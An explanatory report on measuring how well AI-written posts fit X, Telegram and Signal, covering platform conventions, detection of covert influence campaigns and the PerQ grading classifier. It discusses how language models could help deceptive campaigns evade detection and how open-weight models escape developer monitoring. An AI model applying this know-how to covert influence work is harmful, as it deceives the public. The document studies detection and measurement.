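# Measuring how well AI-written posts fit a social-media platform, and what this means for covert influence operations

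## Background: covert influence operations and three different platforms

Platform fit is how closely a text matches the format, tone and engagement conventions of the social-media platform where it will appear. A notice that the town library will now open on Sundays might be one line and a hashtag on X, a few paragraphs under a headline in a Telegram channel, and a quick note in a Signal group asking who wants to come along. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write all of these on request, and researchers have begun to grade the results, in one case from 0 to 3. A library or a shop has harmless uses for this, but somebody running a deceptive political campaign could use it too, and investigators might find the campaign harder to detect if each post fits its platform. Whether that happens depends largely on how the platforms work and how investigators catch campaigns.

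### What makes an influence operation covert

A covert influence operation is a deceptive attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) uses nearly the same definition, but also includes attempts that hide the intentions of those behind them.

Covert influence operations differ from open propaganda because they conceal who is behind them. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry et al., 2023) defines propaganda as a deliberate attempt to shape perceptions and direct behaviour in an actor's interest. This definition does not require concealment, so a foreign ministry that praises its own policies from its own named account is making propaganda.

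A covert influence operation can use true content, so it is not the same as disinformation, which is content that its source knows to be false, though people often confuse the two. The Russian campaign in OpenAI's report promoted the website of a supposed expert institute. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copies of material published elsewhere, some of it real scholarship under the wrong author's name. A fact-checker could have found little to correct in that scholarship. The deception was about who had written the articles and who was promoting them.

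Spam is unwanted bulk messaging, usually meant to sell something. Unlike the people behind a covert influence operation, the seller may be open about who they are. The spam ban in Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* covers unsolicited advertising and commercial harassment, and doesn't mention politics. Spam and influence operations can still look alike from outside, because both can involve many accounts posting the same link repeatedly. A spam filter may well remove part of an influence operation without anyone learning what it was.

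Goldstein and colleagues use a scheme from the disinformation researcher Camille François that distinguishes between a campaign's actors, their behaviour and the content they spread. "Covert" describes the actor. Tailoring a post to a platform changes only the content, which matters for detection.

### Who sees a message on X, Telegram and Signal

X, formerly Twitter, is the most public of these platforms. Accounts are open to everyone by default, according to eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, though owners can make them private.

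Telegram is harder to classify, because it is both a private messenger and a publishing platform. Besides one-to-one chats, it offers groups of up to 200,000 members and channels, which broadcast to an unlimited number of subscribers. Channel posts appear under the channel's name and picture, not the writer's. New subscribers can read everything the channel has ever posted, according to Telegram's *Channels FAQ*. Subscribers cannot see one another, because only administrators have the subscriber list, and they cannot comment in the channel itself (Lokot and Wijermars, 2026, *Telegram as a Developing Political Actor*). However, Kloo, Marigliano and Carley (2024), in *Multiplatform Social Cybersecurity Analysis of the Information Environment*, found that most channels have an attached chat where subscribers talk. Since July 2026, owners have also been able to link channels and groups into "communities",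 whose members can see and join the linked chats (Telegram, *Rich Text Editor, Communities, Ephemeral Messages in Groups, 350 Million GIFs*).

On Signal, an encrypted messenger, a message reaches only the members of one chat. Signal's *Group chats* puts the limit at 1,000 people per group. Newcomers can join through a link or a QR code, and an administrator can require approval for each. Activists use such groups to organize street protests, strikes and neighbourhood aid, according to *Creating and Managing Signal Groups*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organization. Group members may know each other, so they would receive a stranger's polished announcement rather differently than people on X would.

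### Length, ranking and forwarding

An ordinary post on X can hold 280 characters. Under the rules in X's *Counting Characters*, a link counts as 23 characters whatever its length, and an emoji counts as 2. Each Chinese, Japanese or Korean character also counts as 2, so a post in those languages can hold only 140. Paying subscribers can post up to 25,000 characters.

Telegram has always allowed longer messages. Text messages are usually limited to 4,096 characters, a figure that python-telegram-bot's *telegram.constants Module*, part of a widely used programming library, takes from Telegram's own documents. Photo and video captions are limited to 1,024 characters, or 4,096 for Premium subscribers, according to Telegram's *Client configuration*. The July 2026 update raised the message limit for Premium users to 32,768 characters. Firm numbers for Signal are harder to find. Whappodo's *Broadcast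 Overview*, a help page from a seller of mass-messaging software, lists both 4,096 and 1,950 characters, but these may be limits of the vendor's tool rather than of Signal itself.

The length of a post depends partly on a platform's rules and partly on its customs. X lets subscribers publish essays, for example, so a subscriber who keeps to two sentences is following a custom. Platform fit is mostly about following customs of this kind.

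Ranking also affects who reads a post. Using data from early 2022, Kloo and colleagues described Twitter users as finding new material by scrolling an algorithmically ranked feed and searching hashtags across the whole site. Telegram users at that time had to seek out channels and subscribe to them, and a hashtag search covered only the channels they already followed. Telegram still says it uses no recommendation algorithm to amplify trending content or guess what a user may like. Its search puts verified accounts first and ranks channels and groups by number of subscribers. Lokot and Wijermars, however, write that Telegram lacked algorithmic amplification only "until 2023". The accounts may differ because Telegram now shows people who join a channel a list of similar ones, based on shared subscribers. This list recommends whole channels, so the wording of a single post doesn't directly affect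 it. Signal has no public feed to rank.

Forwarding leaves different traces on each platform. On X, replies, reposts and mentions publicly link accounts. On Telegram, a channel can forward another channel's post, and the original's view count includes views of the forwarded copies. Kloo and colleagues used these forwards to map Telegram channels during the first days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The channels formed three clusters by language. The Ukrainian cluster was almost exclusively anti-Russian, the Russian cluster was nearly all pro-Russian, and the English cluster was contested but mostly pro-Russian. Nobody could make such a map for Signal, and Signal's *Forward* describes forwarding as a quicker way to copy and paste, to at most five chats at a time.

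### What the operator and outside researchers can inspect

Anyone, including the hosting company, can read a public post on X or in a public Telegram channel. Telegram moderates its public content with automated tools and human reviewers. It stores private groups, like other ordinary chats, on its own servers, encrypted with keys that it splits up and keeps in different places. Only "secret chats", which users must switch on, have end-to-end encryption, where only the people in the conversation hold the keys. Lokot and Wijermars note that group chats cannot have it. Telegram says it has never handed over any user's messages. Open Terms Archive's *Telegram expands cooperation with authorities beyond the scope of terrorism* records a change in what else it may disclose. Telegram's earlier terms allowed it to give authorities the IP address and phone number of terror suspects only, but it can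 now do so for a suspect in any criminal case that involves a breach of its rules, if it receives a valid judicial order.

Signal encrypts everything end to end by default and keeps no record of group names or members, so it has little data to give investigators. A US grand jury subpoena that Signal made public in March 2026 covered 37 phone numbers and requested only the times each account was created and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24, and it provided both times for the remaining six.

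Telegram is the easiest of the three platforms for outside researchers to study. Lokot and Wijermars credit it with an accessible API, the interface through which programs request data, at a time when most leading platforms have been restricting theirs. Finding the relevant channels is harder. In 2022 a program could fetch any public channel by name but could not search all of Telegram for a keyword, so Kloo and colleagues searched Twitter for posts about the war, extracted the links to Telegram, and then followed mentions from each channel to the next. This gave them 1,254 channels and, for a single day, 246,272 messages. They acknowledge that the method can miss relevant channels. It also relied on Twitter data that researchers could easily get at the time.

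The EU's Digital Services Act, however, requires some large platforms to give researchers access to data. This is one of the extra duties that apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission designates them (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining VLOP*). The Commission designated X, then still called Twitter, in 2023. Telegram reported in August 2025 that the services it runs that may count as online platforms were well below the user threshold.

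### How a language model writes a post

A language model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Developers then train it further to follow instructions. When a user asks for a Telegram post about the library's Sunday hours, the model computes how likely each possible next piece is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the post is complete. It usually picks with some randomness, so the same request can produce different wording each time.

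A service such as ChatGPT runs its model on the developer's computers, so the developer can keep records of requests, look for misuse and close accounts. OpenAI dealt with the campaign behind the fake institute this way. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that determine its output, and run the model themselves. They can also retrain it for their own purposes, and no company can see their requests or cut off their access by closing an account.

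### Catching a campaign by its text or by its behaviour

Investigators can look for a campaign in the text it publishes or in how its accounts behave. A text detector is a program that estimates from the wording alone whether a machine wrote a text. Coordination detection means finding accounts or channels that act together. For example, twelve accounts that share the same obscure link within minutes of each other every morning are worth investigating, even if their posts are well written. Companies can also use account data that outsiders never see, such as where a login came from. In OpenAI's case, this data showed that the operators had typed their requests in Russian.

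The approaches overlap a little. Similar content is one sign of coordination, and Goldstein and colleagues note that investigators have often found campaigns because many accounts pasted identical text. They expected language models to weaken this clue, since a model can word every post differently. Timing, links and login records do not depend on wording in the same way. Some tools are hybrids, such as the bot detector that Kloo and colleagues used, which combined text and network features. But a bot detector is meant to find automated accounts, and these can post sentences that a person wrote.

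A text detector can only detect whether a machine wrote a text. Many honest people now use AI to write, and Telegram's new editor includes AI tools that draft messages. The articles on the fake institute's website, however, did not come from ChatGPT. Many were real academic work, which even a perfect text detector would have passed.

Real detectors also miss some machine-written texts and wrongly flag some human-written ones, so researchers report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of machine-written texts that a detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 posts, 100 written by a machine and 900 by people. If it flags 80 of the machine's posts and 45 of the people's, its true positive rate is 80 out of 100, or 80%, and its false positive rate is 45 out of 900, or 5%.

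People wrote 45 of the 125 flagged posts, more than a third. That share rises when machine-written posts are rarer. If only 10 of the 1,000 posts were machine-written, the same detector would on average catch 8 of them and wrongly flag about 50 human posts. Most detectors give each post a score, and whoever runs the detector sets the threshold for flagging. A lower threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human posts, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

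## What it means for a text to fit a platform

Platform fit consists of format, tone and engagement conventions. Format covers length, layout and the use of features such as hashtags or threads (chains of linked posts). A list of ten new library books might be a thread on X and a single long post on Telegram. Tone is how formal, personal or playful the writing is. "The library is pleased to announce revised opening hours" is short enough for a Signal group of neighbours but would sound too formal there. Engagement conventions are the usual ways of inviting a response, as when a shop on Instagram asks followers to tag a friend.

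Researchers don't always define platform fit the same way. Macko and Pulver (2025) count all three parts in *PerQ*, which introduced the grades from 0 to 3. Macko (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, describes tailoring to a platform in terms of style and length, but grades the texts on the same scale, which also covers engagement cues.

### Where a platform's conventions come from

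Some conventions follow from a platform's affordances (what its software lets people do), and others are habits that users developed themselves. Gibbs, Meese and colleagues call the combination a "platform vernacular" in *#Funerals and Instagram*. Their standard example of a habit is the hashtag, which Twitter's users established before it spread to other platforms. They studied public Instagram photographs from 2014 tagged #funeral. The most common type was the selfie, and many selfies were taken in a bedroom, a bathroom or a car rather than at the funeral, a pattern that could not have been predicted from a list of Instagram's features.

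When Twitter raised its limit from 140 to 280 characters in November 2017, researchers could measure how a platform's rule affects language. Until then, 9% of English tweets had been exactly 140 characters long. Gligorić, Anderson and West (2020), in *Adoption of Twitter's New Length Limit*, followed a 1% sample of all tweets from January 2017 to October 2019. In the 20 languages they studied that got the new limit, tweets at or just under 140 characters fell from 7.0% of the total to 1.2%. Tweets at or just under 280 characters became more common for about six months and made up 1.5% of the total at the end of the period. The most common length, between 25 and 30 characters, did not change. Twitter kept the old limit for Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Using these languages as a comparison, the researchers estimated that the change made tweets only about 6% longer on average.

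The wording changed too. In *How character limit affects language usage in tweets*, Boot, Tjong Kim Sang and colleagues (2019) compared about 1.5 million Dutch tweets that the same 109,661 users posted in the two weeks before the change and the two weeks after. Abbreviations and slang became rarer. Interjections such as "haha" and "wow" fell by 13% as a share of all words, while articles rose by 6%. Boot and colleagues concluded that the language had become more formal, so a rule about format had altered tone. The average Dutch tweet also grew from 70 to 85 characters, a much larger increase than the 6% in the study above. However, the two studies cover different languages and periods, and some of the Dutch users may have been trying out the new space.

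People who run out of room drop the words they need least. Gligorić and colleagues found that English tweets close to the old 140-character limit had fewer fillers, adverbs and conjunctions than tweets of the same length written after the limit rose to 280, but not fewer verbs or negations. Their earlier paper, *How Constraints Affect Content* (2018), reported initial evidence that tweets shortened to fit 140 characters tended to be more successful than tweets of similar length written without that constraint. Twitter chose 280 by estimating how long tweets would have been without a limit, assuming that people's habits would not change. A follow-up by Gligorić, Częstochowska and colleagues, *Anticipated versus Actual Effects of Platform Design Change* (2022), found that habits did change and that people were again shortening tweets to fit the new limit, though less than before.

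Automated accounts and third-party apps adapted most slowly. In 2019 their tweets in English, Arabic and Indonesian still peaked at 140 characters, Twitter's old limit. A written description of good fit can also go out of date. Macko and Pulver's scale lists hashtags among the features a well-adapted post might use, but NDTV (2025) reported that X was banning them from paid advertisements from 27 June 2025, after its owner, Elon Musk, called them an "esthetic nightmare". Ordinary posts could still include them.

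### What platform fit is not

Group personalization means adapting a text to a kind of reader. A 400-word letter about story time and pram parking suits the parents of small children, but it would be wrong for an ordinary X account even if every follower were a parent. When Macko asked models to write for a group and a platform at once, texts aimed at European conservatives had the best group fit but the worst platform fit. They also had the most noise, such as redundant material, and the poorest language, which may partly explain the result.

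Persona consistency is how closely a text resembles the writing of one particular person. Suppose a retired headmaster signs every tweet with his full name and the date. A model that imitates him well will do the same, even though such signatures are strange on X. *Assessing Capabilities of Large Language Models in Social Media Analytics* (2026) scored generated tweets by their similarity to a user's real ones. A score of that kind would be higher for tweets that included the headmaster's signature.

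A text can fit a platform without seeming human, because many normal posts come from machines. "Sunday: rain until noon, 11°C, wind 20 km/h" looks automated and fits X well. Boot and colleagues discarded 27% of the Dutch tweets they had collected from before the change because those tweets came from bots or other unrepresentative software. A rambling letter to the library that begins "Dear Sir or Madam" is plainly human but fits X badly. Whether posts seem human can also depend on how many one looks at. According to *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026), single generated posts may look plausible while the whole set departs from human patterns.

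How well a text fits a platform is different from how persuasive it is. The post "Sunday library trip, who's in? #booklovers" fits X well enough but gives readers no reason to change their minds. A long, careful argument for opening the library on Sundays might persuade the town council to pay for it, but hardly anyone would read it on X.

Writing quality is also separate from platform fit. A model asked for a Signal message can produce a flawless press release. In Macko's study, judge models (language models that grade texts against written criteria) gave two open-weight models similar scores for linguistic acceptability, 0.93 out of 1 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 for Llama-3.3-70B. Their average scores for tailoring to groups and platforms combined were much further apart, at 2.10 and 1.04 out of 3.

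### Typical fit and promotional fit

"Fits the platform" can mean two things. A text has typical fit if it reads like what ordinary users post there. It has promotional fit if it uses the platform's features to win engagement, such as likes, comments and shares. A social-media manager may want promotional fit, but most people on most platforms don't write that way.

The clearest numbers come from LinkedIn. In *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) searched public posts of at least 50 words for certain features and compared each post's reactions and comments with those on the same author's other posts. The percentages below come from 559,149 posts, with the other measured features held constant.

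| Feature of the post | Share of posts | Reactions and comments |
|---|---|---|
| Hashtag | 48.7% | 4% fewer |
| Link | 23.0% | 17% fewer |
| Question at the end | 9.7% | 6% fewer |
| Request to share | 5.6% | 9% more |
| Request to comment | 3.1% | 23% more |
| Request to follow | 2.4% | 9% more |

All three of the more common features were associated with less engagement, and all three types of request with more. The study is correlational, so people who ask for comments may also be doing other things to get them. The researchers found the requests by searching for set phrases, so they will have missed some, but at most about one in nine posts contained any of these phrases. Such requests were more common in posts that a text detector scored as more AI-written. Wu and colleagues add that many platforms treat such requests as spam and rank posts containing them lower, so a tactic that wins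 engagement on LinkedIn could reduce it elsewhere.

Macko and Pulver's scale mixes the two meanings of fit. Its top grade, 3, calls for a tone that the platform's audience expects, which is close to typical fit. But the grade's description also includes promotional features, such as cues like "comment below" and a likelihood of high engagement. A LinkedIn post could therefore earn a 3 partly for features that few LinkedIn posts have.

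Marketing studies mostly measure promotional fit, or just appeal. In *Understanding User Engagement with Cross-Platform Social Media Content*, Aldous, Salminen and colleagues (2026) showed 892 American social-media users pairs of posts about the same news videos. The news outlet AJ+ had written one post in each pair and GPT-4 the other, and participants didn't know which was which. They rated GPT-4's calls to action as stronger on Facebook, Instagram and X, and preferred its posts overall on Facebook and X (481 to 377 on X). The researchers didn't ask whether the posts looked like something an ordinary user would write, and the human posts weren't typical either, because AJ+ is a professional newsroom. They describe GPT-4's tone on Facebook as more appropriate, but that result is hard to use because they only asked participants how formal the tone was.

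*RedOne 2.0* (2025) describes a system designed specifically for promotional fit. It rewrites the titles of users' posts on a large social network to raise engagement without changing their meaning. In an online test, human reviewers judged 25.8% more titles to be interactive, and a measure of value to advertisers rose 0.43%.

What is typical also depends on who seems to be posting. "Tell us your favourite book below!" is normal from the library's account but slightly odd from a man who otherwise posts about his allotment. Covert accounts that pose as private citizens would therefore need to fit what is typical for private citizens. A high promotional score is poor evidence that they do, and might even be a reason for suspicion.

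### Cases that strain the definition

The post "libary open sundays at last!" has good typical fit on Twitter. Its length, 28 characters, is in the most common range for tweets in 2017–2019 (though many tweets that short were presumably replies), and people misspell words there every day. But it contains no hashtag or request and could appear on any platform, so by Macko and Pulver's criteria it should score near the bottom of the scale. A grader who wanted to know whether the post would stand out on X would have to ignore most of those criteria.

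A Telegram channel that reposts news articles poses a different problem. Its readers expect a headline and several paragraphs in the flat tone of a news agency, and Telegram's length limit leaves room for them. A grader who looks for a distinctive Telegram style will find these posts formal and generic, but so is everything else in the channel. It makes more sense to compare them with posts in other Telegram news channels than with an average of all Telegram messages, which would include one-to-one chats.

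Large platforms also contain many communities with their own customs. In *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemini imitate Reddit users and compared its comments with real ones on features such as formality, sentence structure and emotion. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) reports that feeds built around a theme or community affect how their users write, so two people on the same platform may pick up different customs. Customs also vary by language, and a tweet that fills the whole space can be ordinary in Urdu but unusual in English. After Twitter changed its limit, 280 characters became the most common length for tweets in Hindi and Urdu, although only 1.5% of tweets across the 20 languages came near that length.

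A measure of platform fit needs to state the platform, language, and kind of account or community it compares a text against. If the comparison group is too narrow, the result mostly reflects fit to one community rather than to the platform.

Private messaging is the hardest case. On Signal, hashtags don't lead to a public feed, and asking people to share with their followers makes no sense because they have none. A message fits if it suits the people in the chat, and what suits a family may not suit a group of activists. Researchers can't easily find out what is typical, because Signal's encryption keeps the messages from everyone outside the chat. The nearest evidence is old and concerns other services. In *Dude, srsly?*, Hu, Talamadupula and Kambhampati (2013) found Twitter's language less informal than that of text messages and online chat, which suggests that a Signal message should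 be more casual than a tweet.

This makes one of Macko and Pulver's results difficult to interpret. They had models write texts for X, Telegram and Signal from news articles, and only 6% of the Signal texts got the top grade. They concluded that Signal was harder for the models. That may be true, but the scale's examples come from X, LinkedIn, Instagram and TikTok, and several of its criteria reward features that would look out of place in a private chat. A news story is also an unlikely starting point for a note to friends. The models may have written poor Signal messages, or the judges may have marked down decent ones for lacking hashtags. It's impossible to tell which from the grades alone. Because of the low scores, Macko's later study replaced Signal with Mastodon, a public network.

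### Could the text move without loss?

Macko and Pulver's description of the lowest grade includes a test of whether someone could paste the text onto any other platform without changing its impact. A three-paragraph Telegram post about the library's new hours couldn't be moved this way, because an ordinary X account would have to cut it. The test is good at catching a press release that was posted everywhere unchanged.

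But it measures how specific a text is to one platform, and a text can fit a platform without being specific to it. "The library is now open on Sundays" would fit on X, on Telegram and in a Signal group. Gibbs and colleagues point out that platforms share many conventions, so texts like this should be common. The misspelt tweet and the news channel's posts would also fit on another platform.

A text can be specific to a platform and still not fit it. Five of the 30 Instagram captions that GPT-4 wrote for Aldous and colleagues contained stray directions, such as telling readers to swipe. A caption that mentions swiping is specific to Instagram and would work less well on X. But it was wrong on Instagram too, because each caption was for a single video and readers had nothing to swipe to. The researchers removed these directions by hand before showing anyone the posts.

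Whether a Signal message would seem out of place on another platform depends on the platform. "I'll be at the library on Sunday, shall I return yours?" would puzzle readers on X, but it would work equally well on WhatsApp or as a text message. It fits private conversation in general, and it is unclear whether Signal has many other conventions for a text to fit.

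## Scoring fit with a written scale, judge models and a trained classifier

To compare thousands of texts, researchers have to turn fit into a number. Macko and Pulver knew of no standard measure for this, so they published their own in September 2025. They wrote a scale with four grades, had three language models grade texts against it, and trained a much smaller program, PerQ, to predict the resulting grades. Any fault in the scale or in the models' grading therefore carries over to PerQ.

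### The four grades

The scale lists four or five criteria for each grade. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| | Grade 0 | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Wrong for the platform, such as a long text on X | Within the length limit, but without the platform's usual layout | Generally right, with room for improvement | Concise and well laid out |
| Tone | Formal or generic | Slightly adjusted | Mostly right, but off in places | What the audience expects |
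| Platform features | None | Few or generic | Relevant, but not used to the full | Used effectively |
| Requests for a response | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Present, but not compelling | Suited to the platform |
| Moving the text elsewhere | No change in impact | Needs only slight editing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A text scores 0 if it shows no adaptation and 1 if it fits on the platform but is otherwise generic. It scores 2 if the writer has clearly made an effort but parts feel unnatural, and 3 if it reads naturally throughout and is likely to attract high engagement.

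These criteria can conflict. A short, chatty post on X with no hashtag or other special feature could earn a 3 for tone and a 0 for features, and the scale has no rule for weighing one against the other. The distance between grades is also undefined. The step from 0 to 1 may be larger than the step from 2 to 3, so an average grade is only a rough guide.

### One notice in four versions

Suppose a water company is about to repair a main and wants to warn two streets on X. Its first draft is a letter:

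> Dear Customer, Please be advised that essential maintenance to the water main in Mill Lane will necessitate the suspension of supply to all properties in Mill Lane and Station Road on Tuesday between 09:00 and 15:00. Customers are requested to make appropriate provision in advance. We apologise for any inconvenience. Yours faithfully, Customer Services

This earns a 0. It is too long for an ordinary post on X, at about 350 characters, sounds like a form letter, and uses none of the platform's features, so the company could post it anywhere else with the same effect.

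> The water supply to Mill Lane and Station Road will be interrupted on Tuesday from 9 am to 3 pm for repairs. We apologise for any inconvenience. #water

The second draft fits in one post, so its score rises to 1. But the apology is still generic, and the hashtag is too broad to help anyone find the notice. The company would only have to delete the hashtag to reuse the text on Telegram.

> No water in Mill Lane or Station Road on Tuesday, 9am–3pm, while we repair the main. Fill a few bottles the night before! 💧 Please like and share this important information. #MillLane #StationRoad

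This post deserves a 2. It is direct and friendly, and residents who search for their street can find it. But the request to like and share is stiff and doesn't match the rest.

> Mill Lane and Station Road: your taps have Tuesday off 🚰 No water 9am–3pm. Fill the kettle on Monday night, and repost so the neighbours aren't caught mid-shampoo. Updates in this thread 👇 #MillLaneWater

The last draft meets the criteria for a 3 because it is snappy, gives people a reason to repost, and uses a thread for content that suits one.

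A judge who finds the shampoo joke forced might give the last draft a 2, and one who doesn't mind the stiff request might give the third a 3. Residents might prefer the second draft, since it contains everything they need to know and a water company doesn't have to be funny. It still scores near the bottom because the scale favors promotional features regardless of who is posting.

### Grading 25,200 texts

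Macko and Pulver took 100 news articles in each of seven languages (English, French, German, Hungarian, Italian, Russian and Slovak) from MassiveSumm, a multilingual collection. They used six open-weight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families: Google's Gemma-3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama-3. Each model wrote a new text from the article's headline and rewrote its body, and did both tasks for X, Telegram and Signal. Each article therefore produced 2 × 3 × 6 = 36 texts, and the 700 articles produced 25,200.

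Three other open-weight models served as judges: Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, Aya-Expanse-32B and QwQ-32B. The last number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters. Each judge graded every text against the scale. A text received the grade that at least two judges gave it, or the lowest grade if all three differed.

The rule for three-way splits is harsh. A text with grades of 0, 2 and 3 gets a 0, although two judges rated it at least moderately well adapted. Taking the middle grade would have been a more natural compromise. Macko and Pulver don't report how many texts this rule applied to.

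| Final grade | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,135 | 16.4% |
| 2 | 11,360 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 2,813 | 11.2% |
| 0 | 6,874 | 27.3% |
| No usable grade | 18 | 0.1% |

Eighteen texts have no grade because judge models sometimes answer in a form that neither a program nor a person can read as a number.

All three judges agreed on 43% of the texts. If each had picked grades at random in the proportions shown in the table, all three would have matched roughly 12% of the time, though this estimate is imprecise because a single judge may use the grades in different proportions from the majority. The judges clearly did better than chance, but the raw 43% overstates how much better. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes the same problem in safety grading, where judges labeled most answers "safe" and so seemed to agree more than they did.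 It recommends measures that correct for chance, but PerQ's developers report none for their judges.

The judges agreed least on grade 1. They were unanimous on 5,207 of the 11,360 texts with a final grade of 2, or 46%, but on only 153 of the 2,813 with a final grade of 1, or 5%. Some of the 1s must come from three-way splits between 1, 2 and 3. So a final grade of 1 often means the judges disagreed, rather than that they all saw slight adaptation.

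### Training PerQ on the votes

PerQ is a classifier, a program that assigns each text one of the four grades. Macko and Pulver made it by further training a small existing language model on texts paired with their final grades. Unlike measures that compare a text with one written by a person, PerQ needs no reference text.

They used 1,300 texts of each grade for training, 500 of each for checking progress during training, and 1,000 of each for the final test. The number of texts with the rarest grade seems to have limited these amounts, since they include 2,800 of the 2,813 texts graded 1. Because every grade has the same number of texts, the grade on which the judges agreed least makes up a quarter of PerQ's training data, more than twice its share of the whole collection.

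The researchers tried eight base models of different sizes. Five of them are shown here, with the judges for comparison:

| | Parameters | Accuracy | Time for 4,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 billion | 0.697 | 130 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 0.696 | 208 seconds |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.6 billion | 0.689 | 60 seconds |
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | 0.4 billion | 0.688 | 46 seconds |
| XLM-RoBERTa-Base | 0.1 billion | 0.642 | 7 seconds |
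| The three judges together | 88 billion | – | about 5.6 hours |

PerQ's accuracy of 0.697 means that it predicted exactly the grade produced by the judges' vote for about seven in ten test texts. Random guessing would score 0.25, because the test contains equal numbers of all four grades. On the full collection, always predicting grade 2 would be right 45% of the time, so PerQ's lead over the simplest baseline would probably be smaller there.

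A classifier can be accurate overall and still miss nearly every text in one grade, so the researchers also report a macro F1 score. For each grade, F1 combines the share of PerQ's assignments to that grade that were correct with the share of the grade's texts that PerQ identified. Macro F1 is the average over the four grades. The scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.70, almost the same as the accuracies, which suggests that PerQ didn't miss most of the texts in any one grade.

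The third statistic, Spearman's correlation, measures how closely two sets of grades agree on the order of the texts. It is 1 if the order is identical, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. For all eight base models, the correlation between PerQ's grades and the judges' was above 0.8. Predicting a 2 where the judges gave a 3 lowers accuracy as much as predicting a 0, but it disturbs the order much less. A correlation above 0.8 with accuracy below 0.7 therefore suggests that most of PerQ's mistakes are off by only one grade.

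This test was fairly easy in that its texts resembled the training texts. Each article was the basis for 36 texts, and Macko and Pulver describe their split between training and test texts as pseudo-random and balanced by grade. Unless they also kept each article's texts together, the training data will have included versions of many test articles. The test also used the same platforms, languages and text-writing models as the training, so it can't confirm Macko and Pulver's claim that others can reuse PerQ on different data without retraining it.

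### What PerQ saves

The judges needed about 20,000 seconds to grade the 4,000 test texts, and the slowest version of PerQ needed 208, which is the basis for the claim that PerQ is 96 times faster. The most accurate version is about 150 times faster, and the smallest nearly 2,900 times. These timings leave out repeat runs when a judge failed to give a readable grade, so PerQ's speed advantage is probably larger. PerQ also needs less than a twelfth of the graphics memory the judges used, although the judges could have run in less memory at a lower speed.

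Creating the classifiers' training data still requires running the judges once. Macko and Pulver estimate that their judges used about 2,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour) and that training the classifiers took about 50. At the speeds they measured, grading all 25,200 texts once should have taken only about 70 GPU-hours, so repeat runs and other experiments presumably account for most of the rest.

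Macko later described this kind of classifier as slightly less accurate than the judge models and best suited to collections of thousands of texts. His January 2026 follow-up had 17,280 texts, but he used the three judge models again.

### Checking the grades against people

No human has rated how well the texts in the PerQ dataset fit their platforms. Macko and Pulver considered a human study infeasible because of the number of languages, the time, the cost and doubts about whether others could replicate it. The 0.725 correlation with human judgment that they report is for a different classifier, which they trained to grade group personalization.

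The data for that classifier came from *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (Zugecova, Macko and colleagues, 2024), in which six models wrote English news articles supporting false claims. Many of the articles were adapted to one of seven groups of readers, such as students or parents. Five of the authors graded 109 of the articles from 0 to 3 for how well they suited the intended group. Macko and Pulver trained their extra classifier on the other 2,159 articles, using grades from judge models, and compared its predictions for the 109 with the five authors' majority grade.

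Its accuracy was 0.57, and it completely failed to predict grade 2, which was rare in the training data. The correlation of 0.725 is still good evidence that a small classifier can learn something from judge models that people would recognize. But the judges, the kind of text, the type of tailoring and the scale all differed from PerQ's. On the older scale, a 2 meant the adaptation was illogical or forced, whereas on PerQ's it means a moderately good fit. The result supports the training method but gives little reason to trust any particular grade from PerQ.

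In the older study, the average correlation between two of the five raters was 0.62. All five gave the same grade to 33% of the articles, and at least three agreed on 90%. The raters were colleagues on the same project and had written guidelines with example passages, so strangers might agree less. When raters disagree, no grading program can match all of them.

Zugecova and colleagues compared the average grade of their three judge models with the average human grade. The correlation was 0.76, and after rounding, the two averages were identical for 56% of the articles. On whether an article showed any adaptation at all, the models and people agreed for 92% of the articles. The judges' middle grades were the least reliable. When a judge gave a 0 or a 3, at least one of the five people had given the same grade in 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge and the grade. For 1s and 2s, this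 happened in less than 56% of cases, even though matching one person in five is an easy test.

The PerQ judges' poor agreement on grade 1 fits this pattern. So does a result from Macko's follow-up, which used the same three judges and voting rule, where the judges rarely gave a 3 for platform fit. He suspected that they had misinterpreted the grade descriptions, and advised readers to treat 2 and 3 as one category. That seems sensible, but it means the grades can't reliably separate a decent post from an excellent one. The water company's third and fourth drafts, for example, would count as equally good.

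Zugecova and colleagues warned that such grades could be much less reliable with other languages, styles of text or judge models, and that researchers should check them against human grades again each time one of these changes. PerQ differs from their study in language, style of text and judge model.

### Why three judges, and what they share

Macko and Pulver used several judges because any single model has its own biases. The older study gave a more specific reason. Language models tend to give their own writing higher grades, and the study's three judges had written some of the articles they graded. PerQ improves on this because none of its judges wrote any of the texts. However, one judge, QwQ-32B, belongs to Alibaba's Qwen family, as do two of the six models that wrote the texts, so a third of the texts came from models related to it.

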